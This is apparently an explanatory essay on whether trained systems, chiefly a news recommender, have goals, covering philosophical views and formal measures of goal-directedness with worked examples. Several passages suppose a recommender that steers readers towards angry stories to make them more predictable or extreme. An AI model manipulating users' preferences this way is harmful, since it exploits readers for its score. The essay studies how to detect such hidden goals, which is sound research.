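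This raises the standard of evidence for predictors. Even if researchers found a state that represented readers' future predictability and influenced the rankings, they would still have to show that other parts of the system don't routinely cancel its effect.

Some philosophers doubt that what a state represents is as objective as realists suppose. In *Content is pragmatic*, a response to Shea's earlier book on representation, Egan argues that Shea can say exactly what a state represents only by appealing to practical considerations, and that such content is a heuristic for the scientist. If Egan is right, the claim that a state represents future predictability is partly the researcher's interpretation. Engineers can still measure the state's effect on the rankings, which doesn't depend on that interpretation, by altering the state and observing what changes.

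### Degrees of agency

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* avoids choosing between Dennett and the realists by scoring systems on several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (starting to act without a prompt, and relying on what one has learned), efficacy (affecting the world without anyone's help), planning, and acting for reasons. A system that lacks goal-directedness scores nothing on the others. Otherwise, a system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. Dung notes, for example, that a language model without added tools only produces text, which changes nothing until a person acts on it.

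Dung's minimal form of goal-directedness follows Dennett. A bacterium has it because it reliably avoids harmful surroundings. The more demanding form requires a system to represent separately how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and to combine the two when choosing. A system that doesn't do this may act from habit, having learned that an action is good in a certain situation without representing what the action is good for.

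Psychologists use outcome devaluation experiments to distinguish goal-directed action from habit in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant to the rat while it is away from the lever, and then test whether it still presses when no food arrives. A rat that presses less is using what it knows about the food, while one that presses as much as before is acting from habit. The lookup table would fail any such test that its authors hadn't foreseen.

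Dung's examples are less convincing at the bottom of the scale. He argues that a pocket calculator has no goal because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. Yet he credits large language models with the goal of accurate text prediction because, he says, attributing that goal to them is the best way to predict them. A model that outputs probabilities for the next word doesn't maintain anything either, and saying that it aims at accuracy adds little to saying that it predicts well. By the standard Dung applies to the calculator, a click predictor has no goal.

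Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) apply a stricter standard and argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they operate within pre-programmed objectives. But engineers program the objective of the training process, and the finished model may not have that objective.

### Purpose without a purposer

Natural selection is the closest precedent for products that seem to have purposes nobody gave them. Female rats kill malformed offspring, and biologists explain this by saying that the mothers know the young won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. The rats need not have had any such thought. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. They explain why selection favoured a trait, though neither the animal nor anyone else had them in mind. A recommender's tendency to favour angry stories could also have a free-floating rationale, if engineers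 kept the most accurate of ten versions and that tendency had made it accurate.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha asks when biologists may treat organisms or natural selection as agents. Wilson explains in a review of the book that Okasha separates talk about the products of selection from talk about selection itself. Biologists may reasonably describe a cactus as growing spines to survive. Describing natural selection as an agent more often leads to confusion, and Okasha finds no general theoretical guarantee that selection maximises fitness.

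In machine learning, engineers write down the loss and a procedure that lowers it, so "training seeks low loss" is a safer claim than "evolution seeks fitness". But the trained model's goals are in doubt. Okasha's justification for treating organisms as agents doesn't automatically apply to trained models, because it depends on what organisms are like.

An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single end, its fitness. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose, and Shea bases his requirement for AI systems on the same idea. Some flowering plants do not meet the condition. Genes in their mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy, make the plants male-sterile because this helps those genes to spread. Male sterility makes no sense as the plant's goal, though biologists can treat it as the genes' goal. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. One could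 say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria, and human agents are at least as divided.

A commercial feed may resemble the plant. If one team trains it to get clicks, another limits angry posts and a third sells placements, an analyst may learn more by asking what each component is for than by asking what goal the feed as a whole has.

Even when a behaviour has a goal, the goal may differ from the benefit that selection favoured. Some freshwater plankton move up and down through the day, and experiments with artificial lights can show that they do this to keep the light around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks the advantage is probably something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. Changing the light tests what the plankton are pursuing, just as moving the news recommender to a country where angry stories make readers erratic would test what it is pursuing.

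Biologists disagree about whether talk of agents is healthy. The evolutionary biologist Gardner (2019) defends it as a tool in his review of Okasha's book. People who are stumped by a logic problem often solve it at once when someone rephrases it in terms of agents with goals, and biologists who think this way are more likely to notice patterns and derive testable predictions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls the habit "Darwinian Paranoia". *Agential thinking* recounts Dennett's complaint that the phrase was brilliant propaganda with little argument behind it. Gardner's defence is persuasive about where hypotheses come from, but a hypothesis reached by imagining what a recommender system wants still needs the same testing as any other.

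### Verdicts on a click predictor

Arguments like these can settle what counts as a goal, but not whether a particular system has one. The main positions imply the following about the simplest click predictor, one that engineers trained on a fixed record of separate clicks and then left unchanged.

| Position | Verdict on the click predictor | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | "It wants a click" only restates the design | Many correct forecasts from a goal that the design description misses |
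| Searle | Any goal is merely as-if | Signs of the kind of causal structure that produces thirst in animals |
| Block | Behaviour alone can't settle the matter | Facts about how the system produces its outputs |
| Shea | No goal unless internal states represent an outcome and guide behaviour | Such states, with some unity among them for fuller agency |
| Dung | Probably none, as with a calculator | Seeking the same state in varied conditions, or, for the demanding form, passing a devaluation test |

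None of these positions gives a reason to ascribe a desire for extreme readers to this model, but they would disagree about stranger findings. Suppose engineers discovered a state that represented next month's share of habitual readers, and that turning it up moved angry stories to the top of the page. Shea would have much of what a realist needs, while Dennett would ask whether knowing about the state improved anyone's forecasts. Searle would still see no desire, since a state can steer rankings without the machine wanting anything. If the engineers instead found only a giant lookup table behind a feed that behaved as if it pursued clicks in every test, Dennett's criterion would still favour ascribing the goal, but Block and Shea would refuse to ascribe it.

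## Formal measures of how well a goal explains behaviour

Dennett's test for a desire is whether ascribing it improves our predictions, but he never said by how much. Several groups have since tried to measure the improvement. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) agrees with sceptics that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own, but finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents that browse the web and carry out long projects. Levine thinks people who distrust the stance deserve an answer, and that a mathematical answer would define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them.

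### Odds for an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system that takes inputs and produces outputs. A device description states what the system does with each input, while an agent description states what the system is trying to achieve, and the observer infers its behaviour from that goal. For example, "It puts the item most likely to be clicked first" is a device description.

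The observer has a whole collection of models of each kind, and gives each model a weight according to how plausible it seemed beforehand. To find how well devices as a group explain some behaviour, the observer takes the probability that each device model gave to that behaviour, multiplies it by the model's weight and adds up the results. Call the total M_d, and call the same total for agents M_g. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

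P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves one square at a time around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices could react only to their own last move and to whatever was in the square ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ ways of assigning a move to each. Their agents knew the map and had one of the balloons as their goal. An agent made one of the best available moves most of the time and some other move with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know how often the agent errs, the calculation averages over all values of ε.

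The results are negative log likelihoods, which are the log loss from the news example added up over all the moves. A lower number means a better explanation. For a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, the device explanation scored 18.16 and the agent explanation 11.31. The difference is 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds |
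|---|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Nearly 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reflex would rarely have reached it. The random moves fit both kinds of model badly. The formula still gives a 92% probability that they came from a device, because it allows only two answers and the device models fit slightly less badly.

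In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon but changed course before reaching it and went to another. Devices scored 64.5 and agents that stick to one balloon scored 92.1, so an observer who considered only those agents would have favoured a device by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on. These agents scored 30.3 on the same moves, so changing the observer's list of models shifted the odds to about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

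The list of devices matters just as much. It did not include a device that could sense the direction of the magenta balloon and always moved towards it, though such a device would have predicted the direct run about as well as the agents did. For the news recommender, the list would have to include any company rule for showing unlikely articles on purpose.

To try to avoid this, an observer could put every possible device on the list. Orseau and colleagues consider an observer with unlimited computing power who treats every computer program as a device and gives shorter programs more weight. But one of those programs is a planner that takes a goal and works out the best moves. The observer can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by combining the planner with the agent's goal, which adds a fixed number of bits however long the run lasts. Like Nozick's Martians, this observer gains little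 by ascribing goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run, since planning is slow. But if that penalty applies to devices and not to agents' planning, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They don't derive the size of that heavier penalty from a more basic principle.

Their remarks on real systems are easier to apply. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The simplest click predictor is borderline for the same reason. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, can play well without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of this network, by contrast, would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants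 to win at go" is short and predicts a lot. The intentional stance can therefore be useful for a system that doesn't plan, and winning would be an as-if goal of the network.

### Scoring one goal at a time

These odds compare agents as a group with devices as a group. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which instead measures how well one particular goal predicts a system's choices.

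They represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. To predict behaviour from a goal, we also need to know how good the system is at pursuing it, and it would be odd to say that only perfect performers have goals. So for every average utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This gives a family of models, ranging from one that chooses blindly to one that never makes a mistake. They then find the model in the family that best predicts the real system, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

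MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(choice | observation) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here U is the goal, π is the system's actual behaviour, π′ is a model from the family, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the system's choices, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best model in the family also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log probability of its predictions is

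0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Someone guessing by tossing a coin would average ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is therefore

−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score 0. The score can be read as the average evidence that each choice gives for the goal over pure chance. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.193, so twenty of its runs would typically give odds of about e^(20 × 0.193), or 47 to 1, in favour of the goal.

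A mouse that ran *away* from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because reliable avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than reliable pursuit, but they note that such a mouse's score could be made negative.

MEG also compares a goal only with chance, which is a more serious limitation for the dispute about recommenders. Software that sorts articles by how likely they are to be clicked will score very high for the goal of getting clicks today, because random sorting predicts its behaviour very poorly. But a description of its design predicts its behaviour just as well as the goal does, and only a comparison with devices would reveal that.

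MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system can't be directed at anything it has no power to affect. If none of its choices affects the outcome, every way of behaving gives the same average utility. The most random of these is to choose each option with equal probability, so the goal predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance and the score is zero. For example, a forecaster whose forecasts nobody sees can't affect whether it rains, so it can't be directed at rain.

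The news model's score for making readers predictable depends on where the model is running. While engineers test it on a fixed record of last year's clicks, its outputs can't change the readers, so the score is zero. Once the model ranks articles for live readers, its outputs do change them, and the score can be positive with the same parameters. The theorem rules out some goals for a system in a given setting, but it doesn't show that the system would remain harmless in another.

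### Clicks or predictable readers?

Suppose that each morning the recommender chooses between a calm lead story and an angry one for the reader who has come to prefer angry stories. This reader clicks on 10% of angry stories and 7% of calm ones. Suppose also that the model's predictions about its readers are correct 84% of the time if the recommender leads with angry stories, and 75% of the time if it leads with calm ones. The recommender leads with the angry story on nine mornings out of ten.

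For the goal "maximise clicks", the best model in the family also picks the angry story 90% of the time, and the score is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37.

For the goal "make users predictable", the best model also picks the angry story 90% of the time, and the score is again 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. Here, the utilities for predictability are three times those for clicks, plus 54 percentage points. With only two outcomes, any two goals that favour the same one are related in this way, so they get the same score.

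The same thing happens with a hundred articles and many kinds of reader if the recommender always leads with the single article that both goals favour, because both goals then get the maximum score. Occasional mistakes might help tell the goals apart. A system that pursues clicks should usually err towards the second most clickable article, which may not be the second-best article for predictability. But it would be risky to base an accusation on the pattern of a recommender's mistakes.

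A better way is to find cases where the goals predict different choices. Suppose that on half of all mornings the alternative to the angry story is celebrity gossip, which gets 13% of clicks but leaves the model right only 75% of the time. The recommender leads with gossip on nine in ten of those mornings, and still prefers anger to calm on the other half. Seeking clicks explains both patterns, and that goal still scores 0.37. Seeking predictability explains the preference for anger over calm but gives the wrong prediction about gossip. No single level of competence fits both patterns, so that goal scores zero.

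The engineers could work this out because they can try different rankings on live readers and measure what follows. MacDermott and colleagues list the need for such access as a limitation, since no one can compute the score from a record of past behaviour alone. An outside researcher with a year of screenshots could not compute it, and a company that looked for such cases would be experimenting on its readers.

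People often suspect that a system has a goal without being able to specify it. For example, MacDermott and colleagues note that someone may suspect a recommender of trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. They therefore extend MEG to search many possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. They tested this in CliffWorld, a windy grid where a system must reach a goal at the top right without being blown off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed the behaviour for it, the score for that goal fell, because more ways of behaving would do well by accident. The search still found high scores by settling on a narrower goal that included only the nearest squares, which predicted the behaviour better than the goal used to compute it.

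By another theorem, a system that affects a later outcome only through an earlier one scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Suppose the recommender affects the year's total clicks only through the habits readers have formed by February. If it is directed at the year's clicks, it will score at least as high for those habits. This helps anyone looking for long-term goals, because evidence of them must appear early. But a system with a high score for changing readers' habits may not be pursuing those habits for their own sake.

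### Many goals for the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour, have known about this ambiguity since the field began. They usually write the goal as a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state or action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour does not determine the reward. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is optimal. And two rewards that differ by more than scale may still favour the same actions in the setting that the researcher happens to observe, as clicks and predictability did on mornings without gossip.

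The third kind of ambiguity shrinks when researchers can watch the system in more settings. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that if two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, they differ only by a constant. "Clicks" and "clicks plus five", for example, are in practice the same goal. Nobody can observe every task, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that far fewer can be enough. If a system's choices are random in a known way, researchers can recover its reward up to a constant by watching it in sufficiently different environments. They can also do this in a single environment, by watching the system pursue the same reward with two different degrees of patience.

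These results support tests like moving the recommender to a new country, but they assume that the system pursues one reward in all the environments, and address only how to infer which reward it is. A click predictor may not pursue such a reward. If it were a collection of separate habits, the method could still produce a reward, and the engineers would have to check whether that reward predicted behaviour in an environment they hadn't used to infer it.

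The inference also depends on a model of how the system turns goals into actions, and a wrong model can give a wrong goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can differ from the standard models before this happens. In the news example, suppose a company rule forces a calm story to the top every fifth morning, and the software would otherwise always choose the angry one. An analyst who doesn't know about the rule will treat the calm mornings as random slips and give the recommender a score of 0.19, the same as the 80% mouse, instead of the maximum of 0.69.

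### A goal for everything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, drop the assumption that the observer knows which environment the system takes itself to be in. They imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs and wants to list every combination of beliefs and goals that would make those responses rational.

They represent such a combination by a **teleo-environment**, an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensory inputs. It also produces a success signal, which the system can't see. The system's supposed goal is to maximise the chance that success happens at least once. The environment's responses to actions represent what the system believes, and the conditions for success represent what it wants. If no other behaviour would have a better chance of success in that environment,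 the theorist may treat the system as having those beliefs and that goal. The environment needn't resemble the real one, because beliefs can be false.

Different goals can explain the same behaviour if the ascribed beliefs also differ. A recommender that wants clicks over 100 days, but believes that today's story has no effect on tomorrow's reader, would rank stories exactly like one that wants only a click today. Someone who knew only the rankings could therefore ascribe either goal by adjusting the belief.

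McGregor and colleagues prove that every system fits some description of this kind. For example, in what they call the doom environment, success never happens, so no behaviour does better than any other and all behaviour is optimal. Any system can therefore be described as acting optimally in that environment.

That description doesn't predict anything, so one might demand a teleo-environment for which the system's behaviour is the *only* optimal one. In the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues prove that this condition is still very weak, because every deterministic system (one that always does the same thing after the same history) meets it. Their proof builds a suitable environment for any such system. At each step, the environment gives a three-in-four chance of success as long as every action so far has been the one that system would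 take. After the first action that differs, it becomes the doom environment.

A system that never departs gets a new three-in-four chance at every step, so its chance of eventual success is 100%. One that departs on its third action has had three chances, and fails with probability

(1/4)³ = 1/64.

Any departure from the system's actual behaviour leaves some risk of failure, so that behaviour is uniquely best. A recommender that sorts by predicted clicks would be described as believing that it will fail for ever unless it does so. Dennett's lectern could likewise be described as believing that disaster follows if it moves.

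Systems that behave randomly can't meet the stricter condition. If a recommender tosses a coin to choose its lead story, its chance of success is the average of its chances with each story. One of the stories must give at least that average chance, so a system that always chose it would do at least as well. The theorem therefore separates deterministic from random behaviour, which has little to do with the difference between people and lecterns.

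McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", and name the Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues as one that has to overcome it. It means we can't test whether a system is an agent just by watching it and looking for a goal that would make its behaviour rational, because we will always find one, even if we know exactly how the system would respond to every input.

This doesn't rule out comparisons between descriptions. The made-to-measure environment contains a complete copy of the system's behaviour, so anyone who can state it already has the device description and has only added a goal. By the standard of Dennett's *Real Patterns*, the resulting description compresses nothing. Orseau and colleagues exclude such goals by allowing only four balloons as goals. MacDermott and colleagues face the same problem, because almost any deterministic system gets the maximum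 score if its goal may be about its own actions. They avoid this by considering goals about the world instead. For the same reason, they say that measuring how directed a language model is at the text it produces would be uninformative.

McGregor and colleagues agree that their trivial descriptions would rarely if ever help anyone explain a real agent. Their framework can't yet rank descriptions, which they consider a crucial gap, and they suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can compute or remember. Such limits can change which behaviour best achieves a goal. Suppose a driver with no memory wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. A driver who always turns off will take the first exit, and one who always continues will never leave. A driver who turns off with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest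 when p is one half. So for this goal, the uniquely best behaviour for a driver with no memory is a random one, tossing a coin at each exit.

### Checking the beliefs inside

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that examines a system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) They ask whether each internal state can be read as a set of beliefs, so that the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires when an input arrives and the system always acts optimally given its beliefs and some goal.

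Suppose we read one internal state of the recommender as "70% likely that this reader is a football fan". The reader then skips a football story. If fans skip half of such stories and other people skip 90%, the probability should fall to

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 56%.

If the recommender moves to a state that we have to read as 80%, our interpretation fails and we need another one. A system with mistaken beliefs about its readers can still pass this test, as long as it reasons consistently from those beliefs.

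Unlike the teleo-environments, Biehl and Virgo's approach constrains the system's internals, but it is both too strict and too lenient for trained networks. It requires exact Bayesian reasoning, so a system that reasons approximately, as any large network presumably would, does not qualify at all. Yet a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting on a world that exists only in the interpretation. Researchers have begun to combine behavioural tests with looser checks of internal states, as in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

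### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that all such measures show how well a modelling framework fits a system, and that none detects a property of the system itself. Some of their examples target MEG. If we take away the cheese, or replace the mouse with a stone, we can no longer distinguish pursuit of cheese from random behaviour. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, we can't tell whether the mouse has the goal of collecting black holes. These are weak objections to MEG, because in each case the choices make no difference to the outcome, so the score is zero, which seems right for a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when all possible behaviour scores zero, the score doesn't show that the goal is absent. MacDermott and colleagues would agree, since they treat a low score as a lack of evidence.

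Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse's behaviour may not show whether it wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese today, or whether it would accept cream cheese instead. For any goal, one can add a condition that the observed behaviour also meets. A recommender that seems to seek clicks might seek clicks from adults, or clicks on any day except Christmas. More tests can rule out particular additions, but they can't rule out all of them.

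They also point out that the measures assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice are after the same cheese, one mouse's best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. A similar problem arises with the news recommender, because readers learn to manipulate their feeds and publishers write headlines to suit the ranking software.

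Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't remove the difficulty. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no common trace. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few classifiers failing on small networks. Other researchers often look for goals in a network's activity while it works, which may be easier to interpret than its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard's evidence from biology is more interesting. In recordings they cite, brain cells in mice tracked how far the animal had got through a task, with no need for a separate representation of the goal. If a recommender steered towards predictable readers in a similar way, a researcher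 who searched it for a state representing "predictable readers" might miss the goal.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar view from reinforcement learning. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of these conditions, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

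For the news recommender, the observer must decide whether the system includes only the trained model or also the software that retrains it each night. If the retraining software is included, the system changes its behaviour when readers change. Otherwise the system is a fixed function, and whether it "adapts" by showing different pages to different readers depends on what we count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C can have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, so we need a criterion beyond the behaviour itself, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals to take seriously. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof for later.

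A defender of measurement can accept most of this. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but speed limits can be enforced because everyone has agreed to measure speed relative to the road. Similarly, once two teams agree on the variables, the rival models and the setting, they should get the same score for the same recommender, and either team can be shown to be wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are willing to treat the measures as practical tools if researchers prominently state the assumptions behind them and use them only where those assumptions are reasonable.

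The comparison with speed is too favourable, though, because physicists can convert a speed exactly from one frame to another, but no rule converts the triangle's trillion to one for a device into its 700 trillion to one for an agent. Researchers can still vary the frame and see which verdicts stay the same. A claim that the recommender wants predictable readers would deserve more confidence if it still held after they had added every known company rule to the list of devices, redrawn the boundary to leave out retraining, and scored the system on mornings when getting clicks and making readers predictable called for different recommendations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the effects of a system's actions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might also help to separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit.

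Abel and colleagues propose that we could choose a frame by Dennett's own criterion, using whichever one gives the best predictions. The best frame for the journalist may then differ from the best one for the engineers.

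## Testing whether a system would act differently if its effects changed

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or its rule for choosing actions given what it observes, if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit fits this definition because it will change them if it learns that its customers have become more careful with money. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't fit, since it won't change if a plumber fits a wider pipe.

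Kenton and colleagues offer this test as an alternative to definitions like that of Orseau and colleagues, which they read as treating an agent as a system whose behaviour can be compressed using a goal. They point out that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short to compress. This matters little when there is a year of a recommender's rankings to study. Their more serious objection is that a method that considers only actual behaviour may count the rock as an agent, because the rock blocks the pipe as well as something made to do so.

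### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

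If it chooses left, its chance is

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%.

A mouse that wants the cheese should therefore go right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two percentages swap, and a mouse that learns of the change should go left. The percentages also swap if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose three times in four. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse should go right again, but one that had only learned to head for the cheese would wrongly choose left.

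Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variable in this example. **Object-level variables** describe what happens on one trial: which direction the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. **Mechanism variables** describe how those things come about: the mouse's rule for choosing, how slippery the ice is and how likely the cheese is to be in each place.

Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese once, without warning, after the mouse has settled on its rule. If the mouse still goes right after this post-policy intervention, that reveals nothing about its goals, because it could not have known the cheese had moved. A pre-policy intervention, such as moving the cheese for hundreds of trials, can reveal that the mouse is an agent because it gives the mouse time to learn and change its rule.

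A further experiment can test whether the mouse wants to be in a certain position for its own sake or only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cared about its position only because of the cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. If it keeps adjusting, it must care about the position itself.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

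If an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on as the room gets colder, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

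Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Engineers usually freeze the policy when training ends, and a frozen policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. But training would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects during training. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

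This can make the idea of an agent very broad. In the comments on *discovering agents*, a LessWrong post presenting the work, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the researchers replied that evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different world, so the reflex gets its agency from evolution, just as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers. Okasha would be wary of crediting evolution with agency. The researcher also suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite.

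By these standards, a click model with frozen parameters resembles the thermostat. If football fans lost interest in football, a model that did not use recent clicks would keep putting football at the top of their pages. The company's nightly retraining would correct this, so the model and its retraining together adapt to what gets clicks today. Few people would dispute that, but Russell and the sceptics disagree about whether anything in the system also adapts to its effect on what readers will like later.

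### A test for the news recommender

The reader in the earlier example clicks on 7% of calm stories and 5% of angry ones, but on 10% of angry ones after two weeks of seeing them. Over 100 days, leading with angry stories gets 9.3 clicks and leading with calm ones gets 7, but only because what the software shows changes what the reader likes. Engineers could remove this effect, retrain the recommender and see whether it still leads with angry stories.

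The engineers have to remove the effect of recommendations on readers' tastes without changing anything else. If they kept readers' tastes constant, the retrained model would train on fewer people who like angry stories, and it might recommend fewer such stories for that reason alone. In a simulation, the engineers can avoid this by recording how readers' tastes change during ordinary training and replaying the same changes during the second training run, whatever the software recommends. The model then trains on the same tastes on the same days, but its recommendations no longer affect them.

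If the simulated reader will come to like angry stories after two weeks anyway, there is no reason to sacrifice clicks before then. Leading with calm stories for 14 days and angry ones for the remaining 86 brings in

14 × 7% + 86 × 10% ≈ 9.6 clicks,

which beats the 9.3 from leading with anger throughout. A training process that selects for clicks over 100 days should therefore produce early angry stories when the link is intact and early calm ones when it isn't. A process that selects only for today's click should produce early calm stories in both cases. The engineers then freeze both models and compare their lead stories for the same new reader.

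| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training produces early angry stories, and training without the link produces early calm ones | The training process responds to the effect of recommendations on later tastes |
| Both kinds of training produce the same early stories | No sign of such a response |
| The frozen model from ordinary training drops its early angry stories when engineers cut the link | The model itself adapts |
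| The model from training without the link still makes ordinary readers more extreme | The feedback loop changes readers although training never rewarded that |

If only the training process responds, Russell's worry about training is justified, but the finished model may have only a fixed tendency to show new readers angry stories, without any internal state that represents their future tastes. If neither kind of training produces early angry stories, the engineers should check whether ordinary training ever tried showing them for two weeks, because it couldn't have selected for the later clicks if those clicks never occurred during training.

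The frozen model can detect that the link has been cut only through its inputs, such as a reader's recent clicks. It might drop the angry stories if those inputs showed that the stories weren't changing the reader's habits. But a stored rule to drop any topic that hasn't caught on within a week would have the same effect, so the engineers would need to vary how and when they cut the link to tell the two apart.

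### Cutting the link to the score

Nobody can rerun how live readers' tastes develop, but engineers could approximate the test by giving the software new readers every day, so that it never benefits from the habits it creates. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues tried in simulations, is similar. Engineers could also keep the same readers and change the score.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains why this could work. A recommender has an incentive to control its users' opinions when its recommendations affect those opinions and the changed opinions affect its score. Engineers can remove the second effect by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the users' original opinions predicts. If training then no longer produces early angry stories, it had previously favoured changing users' tastes only as a means to clicks.

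Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried a version of this on simulated users. They let the recommender benefit from keeping users loyal through good recommendations, but removed its incentive to change what users liked. Users' preferences then changed less by the end of training. But even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some change. Preferences also changed faster when users saw the same topic more often. This happens when a recommender predicts users' interests accurately, so in this simulation accurate prediction could change preferences even without an incentive to change them.

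A design meant to cut the link to the score can easily leave it intact. Suppose the engineers fit the model of the original reader to past records, in which people who saw angry stories every day soon began to click on more of them. Over 100 days, those people clicked on an average of 9.3% of angry stories. A model that learned this average would predict 9.3% for a new reader whose real chance of clicking is 5%. Angry stories would again score higher than calm ones, at 7%, so training would still favour recommendations that change readers.

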